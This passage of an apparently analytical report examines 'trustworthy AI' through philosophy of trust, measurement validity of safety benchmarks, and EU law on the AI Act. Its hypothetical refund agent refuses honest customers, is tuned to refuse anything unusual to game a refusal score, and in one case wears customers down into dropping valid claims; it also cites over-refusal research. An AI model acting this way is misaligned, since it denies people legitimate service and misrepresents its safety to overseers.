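| A may feel betrayed if B fails | Affective and normative | No |
| B acts out of good will toward A | Affective | No |
| B acts out of a normative commitment to A | Normative | No |

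AI therefore qualifies as something that can be trusted only on the rational account. But Ryan argues that this account describes reliance rather than trust, because it ignores motives. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh had suggested that people can at least have "quasi trust" in machines that appear to them as social partners. Ryan replies that such trust is misplaced, and harmful because it devalues trust between people, encourages people to see AI as human, and shifts responsibility away from those who develop and use it. These objections do not apply to trust in developers or organisations, which the European guidelines also include.

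Ryan limits the argument to narrow AI, meaning systems for specific tasks. The general-purpose models inside most current products no longer fit that description. The argument applies to them only if being able to do more kinds of tasks doesn't bring good will or moral responsibility. That condition seems to hold, but it makes the argument depend on claims about what minds these systems have, not on how capable they are.

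Other sceptics reach a similar conclusion but rely less on motives. Freiman (2022) surveys several of them in *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'*. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson argues that trust exists only between peers, and that machines are not our peers. She adds that people have no reason to trust the AI as well if they can trace a failure to the humans responsible, as they do when a carmaker's autonomous car crashes. The philosopher Margit Sutrop holds that trust needs two-way communication, in which one party shows competence and commitment and the other wants them to prove trustworthy. Freiman shares the worry about misplaced responsibility but expects the phrase "trustworthy AI" to survive because policymakers, investors and engineers already use it widely.

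In 2024, philosophers building on Ryan's argument objected to any policy label that attaches a moral quality of persons to "AI", including "responsible AI", the phrase that China and India prefer. Many people will read only a policy's title. If it leads them to treat the machine as something that can honour or betray their trust, they may blame the machine for a failure and overlook the company. They may also suffer an avoidable sense of betrayal. Companies also gain a reason to make products seem human, because people tend to trust humanlike machines more. The philosophers propose calling the technology "reliable", "safe", "explainable" and "sustainable" instead. For the people involved, they suggest the phrase "trustworthy *about* AI".

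These critics admit that the danger is speculative, since nobody had tested how the labels affect readers. Their evidence is that people who see a machine as humanlike are more inclined to trust it and to treat it as a moral agent. But a humanlike voice or a chatty manner may well do far more to make a machine seem humanlike than the title of a policy document. Their better argument is that changing the label takes almost no effort, because most of these policies already consist of demands for reliability, safety and similar qualities.

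### Obligations without a mind

Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, draw the opposite conclusion from the same theories. People can ask whether a self-driving car is trustworthy, and the answer can be yes or no, even though the car has no good will. They think a theory of trustworthiness that cannot account for this is too closely tied to human psychology.

On their own theory, someone is trustworthy at a task to the extent that they are strongly disposed to fulfil their obligations to do it, and how strong that disposition must be depends on the context. Hearts and washing machines don't make promises, but they have functions, and a function sets a norm. For example, a heart that stops pumping blood is failing to do what hearts are supposed to do.

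Artefacts can have two kinds of function. A *design function* is what the maker intended the artefact to do. An *etiological function* is something useful that past things of the same kind did, which helps explain why such things still exist. Cutting is a knife's function in both senses. When the two conflict, Simion and Kelp give priority to the etiological function.

They illustrate the conflict with an AI that diagnoses cancer. It works exactly as designed, but its designers have left it unable to recognise the simplest, most common tumours. Judged by its design alone, it would be as trustworthy as a competitor that finds them, which is absurd. Diagnostic systems continue to exist because they recognise tumours, so this one has an obligation to do the same and fails to meet it.

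The theory also gives a reason for including or omitting items on the usual lists of requirements. Simion and Kelp complain that such lists are given without any reason for including, for example, explainability. On their view, it belongs wherever a system's function requires it. A system that scores creditworthiness should be explainable, because people need to know why the bank refused their mortgage. Much of how a diagnostic system works need not be explainable, since most patients would understand little of the explanation.

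### When a system works well against its users

The published objections concern systems that fulfil their functions perfectly but harm someone in doing so. Recommender systems, which choose the next video on platforms such as YouTube, are designed to keep people watching. Platforms keep using them because they do this well, so their designed function is also the one they have acquired through use. Under Simion and Kelp's theory, they count as trustworthy even when they hold viewers' attention with conspiracy theories.

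Credit scoring raises the same problem. Lenders keep using a scoring system because it predicts defaults accurately overall, but it can still be much less accurate for a small minority of applicants. Simion and Kelp's point about explaining a refused mortgage seems open to a similar objection. The applicant is the one who needs an explanation, and it isn't clear that lenders keep using credit scoring because it provides one.

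Defenders of the theory could reply that fairness helps a product survive because customers prefer fair products. Critics answer that this may not be true. The reply would also define trustworthy systems partly by whether people are willing to trust them, when the theory was supposed to explain which systems deserve trust. Adding good intentions to the design doesn't help either. If one recommender is designed to reduce polarisation and only slightly succeeds, while another is designed solely for engagement and fully succeeds, the second fulfils more of its functions and so counts as more trustworthy.

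Another way to avoid the problem is to count only functions that require representing something accurately, such as spotting tumours or recognising faces. That would exclude the recommender, but also a program that writes code, since its function is to be useful rather than to represent anything accurately. Most new AI would then not count as trustworthy, including systems that nobody has reason to distrust.

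One critic proposes to keep the obligations but base them on the role a system plays among people. A diagnostic AI, for example, takes part in medicine, where patients need explanations to consent to treatment. The system needn't explain a case as long as doctors still understand it and can explain it themselves, but it acquires that obligation if they have handed over so much of the thinking that they no longer can.

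This view handles the refund agent well. Suppose shops keep such agents because the agents wear customers down until they drop valid claims. The agent performs its function excellently, but it has taken over a clerk's job, and a clerk ought to treat claims honestly. However, somebody has to decide which norms *should* govern the role, and that requires the kind of moral judgment that a purely functional theory had seemed to make unnecessary.

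### Whether the sceptics assume their conclusion

Some defenders of trustworthy machines say that the sceptics' argument is circular. Their target is Karen Jones, a philosopher who in 1996 denied that trust is an attitude "we can adopt toward machinery", as Freiman notes. For Jones, trustworthy people are competent and also treat the fact that someone is counting on them as a reason to act. The defenders reconstruct the reasoning as follows:

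1. Trustworthiness requires competence.
2. People can hold back a competence that they have, so trustworthiness must also require responding to those who count on it.
3. Machines cannot respond in this way.
4. Therefore machines cannot be trustworthy.

The second step, they argue, solves a problem that only people have, because a machine does not decide to withhold its skill. Applying the extra condition to machines therefore builds the conclusion into the definition. Without that condition, being trustworthy means only being reliably competent. For AI, this means accuracy on the user's tasks that stays high when conditions change, which engineers already know how to measure.

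The charge succeeds only if the sceptics use the claim that machines cannot be trustworthy, or something that depends on it, as a reason for their definition. Baier instead draws her reasons for making good will central from the examples of Kant's neighbours, the shopkeeper, and blackmailers who depend on their victims' fear. Those reasons would be just as good if nobody had built a computer. Her distinction also separates some ways of depending on people from others, so it can hardly be a way to exclude machines. Ryan applies definitions that other philosophers had developed for human relationships. The conclusion follows from those definitions but was not used as evidence for them.

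The defenders' argument also assumes that responsiveness matters only because it makes sure competent people perform, whereas for Baier and Jones the other person's attitude is much of what trust is about. And a language model can get a request right in one wording and wrong in another, so a user may need to know whether it *will* use a skill as well as whether it has it.

Sceptics could still argue in a circle when they respond to counterexamples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes trust between people as the model and states that most philosophers would accept other kinds of trust only if they share its important features. Freiman reports that critics of this approach say people also trust prostheses, guide dogs and institutions. A sceptic can reply that dogs have something like good will and that institutions consist of people. The prosthesis is harder to answer, and a sceptic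 who dismissed it by saying that only persons can be trustworthy would be assuming the point at issue.

So the charge fails against Baier and Ryan, but their argument shows only that machines are not trustworthy in one established sense of the word, which is a weaker claim than "conceptual nonsense" suggests. The standards bodies use another sense, in which a machine can be trustworthy by meeting stakeholders' expectations, even if it has no motives. A definition cannot settle which sense the public understands, so finding out would require a survey.

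### A list of good things

The guidelines might be using "trustworthy" too loosely for either sense. Reinhardt (2022), in *Trust and trustworthiness in AI ethics*, examined roughly 100 guidelines and similar documents from governments, companies and research bodies. They link trustworthiness to transparency, reliability, safety, privacy, fairness, human oversight, environmental well-being, economic growth and much else. No principle appears in all of them as what makes AI trustworthy. Reinhardt concludes that the word is becoming an umbrella term for whatever people consider good, which makes it hard to put into practice.

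A long list may still be measurable, since each item could have its own test. Measurement becomes a problem when items conflict, as transparency and privacy do when they concern the same data. Reinhardt found that the documents rarely consider such conflicts, though NIST's framework, published about six months after Reinhardt's article, does.

Reinhardt also found that most of the guidelines treat trust as a means to an end. According to Australia's framework, for instance, AI will improve well-being and the economy, but only if citizens trust AI applications. Hardly any guidelines mention that people might be right to withhold or withdraw trust. Trust also isn't always good. Baier observed in a Tanner Lecture that the members of a death squad may be wholly trustworthy coworkers.

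Anything that raises users' trust in an AI system, including a friendlier voice, can increase adoption, whether or not the system deserves that trust. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) therefore separates trustworthiness, a property of the system, from trust, an attitude of its users. Users have to match their trust to the system's trustworthiness, so that they neither trust a bad system nor distrust a good one. More trust in a bad system is a worse result, even if more people use it.

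Several of the guidelines also require transparency as a way to build trust. Reinhardt points out that, on an influential sociological view, people need trust only where they are uncertain and have something to lose. Someone who fully understood how the refund agent works would know what it will do. On this view, transparency reduces the need for trust, and that may be a better reason to want transparency.

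### Four worldviews

Broniatowski, Joubin and colleagues (2026), in *The epistemologies of trust*, doubt that better drafting would produce an agreed definition. The eight researchers, all at George Washington University, argue that people disagree about trustworthy AI because they start from different views of what counts as knowledge. They call trust a "boundary object", a sociologists' term for something that several groups share but each interpret in their own way. They distinguish four worldviews:

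- **technocratic:** trust is a matter of metrology, the science of measurement
- **relational:** trust is a matter of agency and a social contract
- **critical:** trust stands in tension with power
- **pragmatic:** trust is "pedestrian verification"

Engineers who set failure rates for the refund agent take the technocratic view. Alexa Alice Joubin defends the relational one. According to the Elliott School's *The Epistemologies of Trust* (2026), Joubin holds that trust emerges between users and AI applications as they interact. Unlike Ryan, Joubin extends such relationships to non-human agents, but considers the tendency to see machines as human a risk. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) criticizes the international debate as too individualistic and so develops a relational account from Ubuntu, an African philosophy that understands people through their relations with others.

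Broniatowski and colleagues want a framework that includes all four worldviews and the contradictions between them. The scheme came out of a discussion among leaders of the university's institutes, so it shows that informed people use the word in these ways but doesn't show how common each use is. It also explains why a dispute can continue after both sides agree on the data. An engineer may accept the agent because it gets one refund in 200 wrong, while a critic of the shop's power objects that a customer who gets a wrong decision has nobody to appeal to. Accepting both worldviews doesn't settle whether the shop may use the agent.

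### What there would be to measure

Each account directs an assessor to different evidence.

| What trustworthiness consists in | What one would measure | In whom |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable competence | Accuracy on the user's tasks, and how well it holds up when conditions change | The machine |
| Good will | How a company treats customers when treating them well costs it money | The developer or the shop |
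| Normative commitment | Whether promises exist, who keeps them, and who answers for failures | The developer or an institution |
| Fulfilling a function | How reliably a system does what has kept its kind in use | The machine, judged against the history of its kind |
| Playing a role properly | Whether customers or patients still get what people in that role owe them | The machine and the people around it |
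| A relationship | How users and the system deal with each other over time | Both sides |

An assessor can find evidence of good will, even though it looks impossible to measure. In Baier's shopkeeper example, a greedy shopkeeper and a kind one will take the same precautions as long as poisoned food is bad for business, so watching them reveals nothing about their motives. They can be told apart when care costs money. An assessor could find out whether the shop repays customers who never noticed an overcharge, or whether the supplier reports a fault that nobody else would have discovered. Such evidence is sparse and won't yield a failure rate.

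*Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* notes that psychologists are validating questionnaires in which people report their own trust in AI. A high score shows that people trust a system, but they could also trust a system that does not deserve it.

Replacing "trustworthy" with "reliable" would lose the least meaning for a tool whose purpose is the same as its user's. Calling a tumour detector accurate, robust and safe leaves out little. More would be lost for the recommender and for the agent that wears customers down, because both are reliable and the complaint is about whom they serve. Adding "safe" and "explainable" would capture part of that complaint, but an agent could be safe and able to explain its refusals while still working against the customer.

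In *Keep trusting!*, Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023) defend the notion of trustworthy AI, but they concede that a purely epistemic account of trust, roughly one that leaves out motives and good will, can hardly distinguish trustworthy AI from AI that is merely reliable. A regulator who writes "trustworthy" but tests only accuracy and robustness has in effect replaced trustworthiness with reliability.

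The sceptics' proposal avoids the loss if people both call the machine reliable and ask separately whether the company is trustworthy about AI. Judging the company takes different evidence from judging the machine, and often a different assessor. *The Many Facets of Trust in AI* (2022) describes researchers' growing interest in structures, such as networks of outside controllers, that could make up for low trust in companies' own commitment to reducing harm. For the refund agent, this might mean an ombudsman who can see and overturn the shop's refusals. A customer could then accept the agent's decisions without having to believe that the software or the shop means well.

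## The social scientists' case for testing what a score means

A shop owner choosing between several refund agents is more likely to look at a score than to examine refusals one at a time, as an ombudsman would. Social scientists who study measurement warn that a score's name is no evidence of what the score measures. They treat safety and trustworthiness as constructs, like intelligence or democracy, which people can't observe directly and have to infer from things they can. On this view, a "safety score" of 95 means nothing until someone shows that it rises and falls with safety.

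### Why a test does not define what it measures

Bridgman wrote in 1927 that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism*, 2009). If that is right, safety is whatever the safety test measures, and it makes no sense to ask whether the test is a good one.

The doctrine won over many physicists at first. Behaviourist psychologists also adopted it, though in a form that Suppe (1998) describes as "transformed beyond his recognition" in *Bridgman, Percy William (1882–1961)*. Most philosophers later abandoned it, partly because it creates too many concepts. Measuring a field with a tape and measuring it with a surveyor's telescope are different operations, so under the doctrine they measure different properties, which leaves it a mystery why the results agree. Five safety tests would likewise measure five kinds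 of safety.

The doctrine also rules out improving a measurement. If temperature is defined as what a certain thermometer reads, that thermometer can't be wrong, and a new one that reads differently can't be more accurate. Bridgman himself saw a problem where instruments reach their limits. *Notes to Operationalism* (Chang, 2019) quotes him asking what it means to say that an electron comes to rest in 10⁻¹⁸ seconds, since such a short time has meaning only through equations that involve other concepts.

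A weaker practice survived, in which researchers still specify a procedure but treat its result as fallible evidence about the property. In 1955 the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl worked out how to gather evidence for a test's construct validity, meaning that it measures what its name suggests. An operational definition helps two people get the same figure for the refund agent, but they still need evidence of construct validity to call it a measure of safety.

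### Which of the four words people will always dispute

Testing a measure is harder when people disagree about the construct. Gallie's *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956) starts with a dispute over whether a picture is painted in oils or tempera. An expert can settle it because both sides know what an oil painting is. With a concept such as democracy, the two sides disagree about the proper use of the word, so no expert can end the argument.

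Gallie set several conditions for such concepts. The word must praise an achievement, and the achievement must have several parts that people can weigh differently. The word's meaning must stay open to revision, each side must know that others dispute its use, and all sides must recognise some original example. Marossi (2021) notes that Gallie meant the account for only a few political concepts, such as democracy and justice.

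Reliability and security mostly don't meet these conditions. People may disagree about which operating conditions or attackers to plan for, but once someone specifies them, there is little left to argue about. Safety partly meets them. A machine that crushes its operator is clearly unsafe, but people can disagree indefinitely about how to weigh an injury against lost money or lost privacy, and about how much risk is tolerable.

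Of the four principles, trustworthiness fits this argument best. Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, reviewed 43 papers from two conferences on AI ethics and concluded that the concept is contested and "shaped by those with the power to define it". They also note that some researchers use the word for users' perception of a system. Separating that perception from the system's actual trustworthiness would remove some confusion, but it wouldn't settle whose expectations a trustworthy system has to meet. That question is much more like a dispute about what democracy means.

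### From a construct to a number

Jacobs and Wallach (2019) argue in *Measurement and Fairness* that people can still measure a contested concept if they say which understanding of it they mean. Their paper brought a method from the social sciences to computer science. In this method, a researcher defines the construct, chooses a *measurement model*, and then tests the results for reliability and validity.

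A measurement model describes how observations depend on the construct. For a person's height, the model can be ĥₙ = *h* + εₙ, where *h* is the true height, ĥₙ is the *n*th reading and εₙ is the error in that reading. If the errors average out to zero, the mean of many readings approaches *h*. But even for height, the errors may not average out. On dating websites, men and women both overstate their height, and men do so more often and by more, so averaging more profiles would not give the true figure. Constructs that can't be observed directly need stronger assumptions. Someone who uses income to measure social status, for instance, will rank a wealthy artist with a low income too low.

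Reliability here describes the measure rather than the AI system, and means that repeated measurements should agree if nothing has changed. Jacobs and Wallach cite an experienced New York teacher whom a statistical model of "teacher effectiveness" scored at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Random errors like this make a measure unreliable, while systematic errors make it invalid. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies this distinction to language models that grade other models' answers.

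Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven kinds of validity.

| Kind | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | A measure of status should not put most baristas above chief executives |
| Content | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | Counting arrests misses crimes that lead to no arrest, and includes false arrests |
| Convergent | Does it agree with other sound measures of the construct? | A teacher scored badly despite excellent reviews from the principal, colleagues and parents |
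| Discriminant | Does it track some other construct instead? | Predicted medical costs partly reflect a patient's access to care, not need |
| Predictive | Does it predict related things that it does not include? | Black and white patients with the same predicted costs were not equally healthy |
| Hypothesis | Does it bear out what people already know about the construct? | People of lower status should tend to have worse health |
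| Consequential | What happens when people act on the results? | Teachers taught to the test when their jobs depended on pupils' scores |

Jacobs and Wallach also argue that disputes about formulas can hide disputes about values. Their main example is COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists showed that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. Its maker replied that a high rating meant the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both claims can be true, and a tool like COMPAS can't satisfy both standards when the groups' reoffending rates differ. The two sides were using different definitions of fairness, and they could not have settled which to prefer by collecting more data.

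Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, extend the method to generative AI. They separate the *background concept*, which is everything people mean by a word, from the *systematized concept*, an explicit definition that links it to observable things. Researchers build instruments and take measurements only after they have that definition. To measure text that demeans social groups, for example, they might list linguistic patterns, such as comparing a group to an animal, and have people count them.

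Wallach and colleagues complain that AI researchers often go from naming a concept to testing for it without first writing down what it means. If the definition exists only in code and scoring rules, few people outside the field can challenge it. If there were a written list of what the concept covers, people with disabilities could point out that it omits calling them "inspirational".

### What reviewers found in existing benchmarks

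In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) studied how often AI researchers validate their tests. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and screening by a language model left 522. From those, 29 expert reviewers selected 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark for language models. Each of these papers went to one reviewer, who coded it with a questionnaire on what the benchmark was meant to measure, its tasks, its scoring and its authors' claims.

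| Finding | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| The paper defines what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| The benchmark uses complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
| Scoring relies at least partly on exact matches with a set answer | 81.3% |
| The paper uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| The paper offers evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

Nearly half of the definitions (47.8%) were of disputed concepts, such as "harmlessness". Bean and colleagues report that almost every paper had a weakness in at least one area. Their percentages are approximate, because reviewers who coded the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (a mean kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review.

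Reviews of narrower fields found similar problems. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) examined 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% reduce safety mainly or entirely to the share of answers that pass or fail. Only 36 distinguish degrees of harm, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale. *Ethical AI Governance* (McCormack and Bendechache, 2024) reviewed 34 papers on evaluating trustworthy AI and found that criteria and metrics were inconsistent even within similar industries.

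### Testing the refund agent's refusal score

Suppose a supplier proposes to measure the refund agent's safety by the share of harmful requests it refuses. The test consists of 500 messages asking for an undeserved refund or for the deletion of someone else's record. The owner runs it on five agents and collects three other measures for comparison. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Agent | Harmful requests refused | Attacks by hired tricksters resisted | Honest but odd requests refused | Upheld complaints per 10,000 messages |
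|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 88% | 30% | 55 |
| B | 95% | 90% | 22% | 20 |
| C | 90% | 75% | 15% | 30 |
| D | 84% | 79% | 9% | 25 |
| E | 70% | 60% | 4% | 40 |

**Content validity.** The test covers undeserved refunds and impostors, but not refusing a customer who deserves a refund or deleting the wrong record by mistake after an honest request. An agent could score 100% and still make both of these errors every day.

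A test can also include things that don't belong. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, asked whether a single tendency to refuse harmful requests explains the results in HELM Safety, a suite of tests from Stanford University. On three of the four relevant datasets, almost every model passed almost every item, so the results hardly distinguished between models. That left HarmBench, with 398 requests and 81 models to analyse.

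Three numbers per model predicted its answers to held-out requests clearly better than one number did, which is evidence against a single tendency explaining the results. The three numbers covered direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. The prediction error (log-loss) was 0.258, compared with 0.322 for the best single-number model. Stewart and colleagues suggest that copyright stands apart because reproducing a text depends mostly on having memorised it. But separating direct requests from scenarios still improved predictions after they removed the copyright items, so copyright does not fully explain why several numbers predicted better than one.

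**Convergent validity.** The refusal score should agree with other measures of safety, such as how well the agents resist people hired to trick them. Spearman's rank correlation measures this agreement as ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between an agent's two ranks and *n* is the number of agents. Agents A and B swap places between the two measures, and so do C and D, so Σ*d*² is 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because two random rankings of five agents would agree at least this well about one time in 15.

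Safety benchmarks can disagree even about the same answers. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested 13 open models on the questions from five benchmarks and scored the answers with all five benchmarks' methods. The scorer from ForbiddenQuestions, which counts almost any answer as unsafe, rated 97% of the answers to that benchmark's questions unsafe. The scorer from JailbreakBench, which requires specific harmful details, rated about 12% of the same answers unsafe. Changing the scorer generally affected the results more than changing the questions, though this held for only 8 of the 13 models.

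Agreement between benchmarks also depended on the type of harm. The average rank correlation between models' results was 0.84 for fraud but only 0.29 for privacy. An owner worried about false refund claims could therefore trust a benchmark score more than an owner worried about customers' personal data could.

A safety score needs **discriminant validity**, meaning it should not mainly track something else, such as a general reluctance to act. The honest but odd requests, such as one from a widow closing her late husband's account, test for this. The agents rank in exactly the same order by reluctance on these requests as by refusal score (ρ = 1). The score therefore tracks reluctance even more closely than it tracks resistance to tricksters, and an agent that refused everything would get 100%.

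Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, found this pattern in real models. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and dropped eight whose results were unsuitable for comparison. Models that did better at refusing harmful requests tended to do worse on tests of whether they refuse harmless ones. Desai and colleagues also found that accuracy on BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. A model can get a BBQ question wrong because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. They caution that weak correlations between safety tests may mean that safety has several parts rather than that the tests are badly made.

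**Predictive validity.** If refusing harmful requests makes an agent safe, agents with higher scores should cause fewer upheld complaints. Comparing the agents' ranking by score with their ranking from fewest complaints to most gives Σ*d*² = 22 and ρ = −0.1, so the score does not predict complaints among these agents. Agent A refuses the most harmful requests but has the most complaints, because it also turns away many honest customers.

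A score can also predict badly because it doesn't account for how often each kind of request occurs. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying a model's failure rate on a test by the share of real queries that are of that kind. In their example, the language model Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 84.8% of those for sexual content. Such requests made up 0.05% and 5.93% of queries, respectively, in a collection of real conversations. Multiplying gives about one failure in 90,000 queries for self-harm and one in 110 for sexual content, which is about 800 times as many. (Yu and colleagues print a figure for sexual content about seven times lower, which doesn't follow from their rates.) The estimate assumes that real requests are as hard to refuse as those in the test. It also leaves out severity, which could easily make self-harm the greater concern.

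### Goodhart's law

A measure can stop being valid once people are rewarded for improving the score. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down when a government relies on it for control. The usual short version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

Suppose the owner offers agent B's supplier a bonus for each point added to the refusal score. The supplier's easiest way to earn it is to tell the agent to refuse any message that looks unusual. The score rises from 95% to 99%, but the agent also refuses more honest requests and resists tricksters no better. Agent B now behaves much like agent A, and upheld complaints rise from 20 to 55 per 10,000 messages. A high score might have reflected skill at telling honest customers from cheats before the bonus, but now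 it reflects the new instruction.

This can happen without cheating because, as Bean and colleagues point out, when many researchers try to improve on the same benchmark, they gradually select techniques that suit that test. They recommend keeping some questions secret and checking whether models have already seen the rest. The owner could also pair the refusal score with a test of honest requests, so that a model can't do well by refusing everything. This makes gaming harder, but the supplier can still neglect failures that neither test covers, such as deleting the wrong record.

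### The example of temperature

Engineers can object that useful instruments often come before settled concepts. People used thermometers in the 17th century, long before physicists had a good theory of heat. Waiting for an agreed definition of temperature would have deprived physicists of the measurements that helped them find one. Wallach and colleagues report hearing a blunter version of this objection in conversation, that current evaluations may be flawed, but they "kind of work" and everyone uses them.

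The history of temperature shows that measurement can come first, but that a lot of checking has to follow. Thermometers filled with different liquids can agree at the freezing and boiling points of water and disagree in between, so they can't all be right. In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault compared thermometers and preferred air to mercury, because mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass gave different readings. He didn't need a theory of heat to make this comparison. It was much like a test of convergent validity, and Jacobs and Wallach ask AI researchers to do the same kind of work.

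Safety scores also lack some of the advantages that thermometers had. Yu and colleagues note that temperature scales are tied to physical reference points such as the freezing point of water. A toxicity score has no such reference points, so halving it may not halve the harm to users. Suppliers also change their products to improve their scores, whereas the freezing point of water doesn't change in response to being measured.

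Engineers have a better reply when the measure is narrow. The shop can check a count such as "wrong deletions per 100,000 messages" against its backups, and can use it without first deciding what safety is. The social scientists' objection applies when someone gives the count a broader name or combines several counts into one score.

A combined score need not measure a single underlying property. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborn babies. It adds up ratings of five signs, including heart rate and breathing, that need not rise and fall together. Doctors can justify using it because it identifies babies who need help. Rabanser and colleagues could defend their average of consistency, robustness and predictability in the same way, if they showed that agents with higher averages cause fewer problems in use.

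## The lawyers' case for leaving the terms open

Engineers and social scientists want people to define a word before they rely on a number to measure it. Legislators often put the word into law first and leave judges and officials to work out what it means in each case. For example, they require drivers to take reasonable care and shops to sell goods of satisfactory quality. Many lawyers would treat "appropriate" in a law on AI the same way, because no single number fits every use.

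Fixed numerical requirements can go wrong, for example in credit scoring. Suppose 3% of a bank's borrowers default. A system that predicts that everyone will repay is useless, but a law requiring 95% accuracy would allow it because it is 97% accurate. The same law would ban a system that catches 80% of defaults and wrongly flags 6% of the borrowers who would repay, because its accuracy is about 93.6%.

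### How judges and officials fill an open word

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand had to decide whether a company had been careless in leaving a barge unattended in New York harbour, where it broke loose and sank. He compared the burden of a precaution, *B*, with the probability of an accident, *P*, multiplied by the loss it would cause, *L*. Under his test, skipping the precaution is careless if *B* < *PL*.

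The owner of the refund agent can make the same comparison. At one wrong deletion every fifty days, the shop loses about seven records a year. If each loss costs a customer 300 dollars, the expected harm is about 2,200 dollars a year. A check that prevents these deletions is reasonable to demand if it costs 1,000 dollars a year, but not if it costs 20,000. Courts seldom do the actual arithmetic, and nobody can when *P* or *L* is unknown. Still, the owner can predict roughly how a judge would reason, even though no statute sets a rate for wrong deletions.

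European lawyers have a standard method for interpreting unclear duties. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) applies it to a code that requires companies providing general-purpose models to allocate responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and checking risks. The report looks first at the ordinary meaning of the words, then at the surrounding text and related law, and then at the purpose of the measure. It also considers whether a reading is proportionate and gives the measure practical effect, and compares the result with practice in other safety-critical industries. It ends with a detailed checklist that a company can work through, though a court could still read the code differently.

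Legislators sometimes explain an open term themselves. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, bans the sale of certain systems that can produce sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban covers even systems not intended for this if such images are a foreseeable, reproducible result and the provider has no "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The preamble lists possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering its output. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or "sufficiently reduce" their likelihood. The explanation is incomplete because "sufficiently" is also an open term, but providers now know which safeguards to consider. The duty also becomes stricter as safeguards improve, without an amendment to the law.

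### "Appropriate" and "acceptable" in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has been in force since August 2024, though many of its duties start later. Its strictest duties short of a ban apply to high-risk systems. These include AI for listed uses, such as hiring and banks' credit scoring, and AI used as a safety component in certain products. A shop's refund agent is probably not high-risk.

Article 15 requires a high-risk system to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". The provider must state the level of accuracy and the metrics in the instructions for use, but the Article sets no minimum. Article 9 requires measures that reduce the remaining risk until it "is judged to be acceptable", but doesn't specify who judges. It also requires tests against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. The bank's supplier therefore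 has to choose a threshold before testing, much as an engineer would, but the Act doesn't say how high to set it.

The EU leaves such details to harmonised standards, which private bodies write at the Commission's request. It has made product law this way since 1985, with legislators setting "essential requirements" and standards bodies supplying the technical content. For AI, the Commission turned to the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, whose joint committee JTC 21 has worked on AI since June 2021.

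The European Commission explains that it assesses a finished harmonised standard and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, a provider that follows the standard has a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities presume its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Providers may ignore the standard, but then they have to show compliance in some other way. Under Article 82, authorities can also demand changes to a system that complies with the Act but still endangers people.

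Courts also keep a role. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), a dispute over rock fill that had damaged a building in Dublin, the EU's Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard is part of EU law once its reference has appeared in the Official Journal. It also held that the presumption attached to the standard did not bind Irish judges when deciding whether the fill was of "merchantable quality" under Irish sales law.

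### The late standards

The standards that would explain Articles 9 and 15 are not ready. According to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), the Commission announced the first reference to a harmonised standard for high-risk AI on 19 October 2026. That standard covers how providers organise quality management, so it does not settle how accurate a system has to be. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) and *prEN 18282* (2026) list planned dates for two others.

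| Standard | Subject | Duty in the AI Act | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Article 17 | Reference in the Official Journal |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Article 9 | Draft, with publication planned for 30 March 2027 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Article 15 | Draft, with publication planned for 12 January 2027 |

The European Commission examined whether ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard that many companies already use, could fill the gap for quality management. It rejected the standard because its concept of "risk" differs fundamentally from the Act's.

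To save time, the standards bodies decided in October 2025 that drafts could skip the final formal vote if the consultation before it went well. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), JTC 21 would then deal with any comments in the next version. The bodies called the measure exceptional and temporary.

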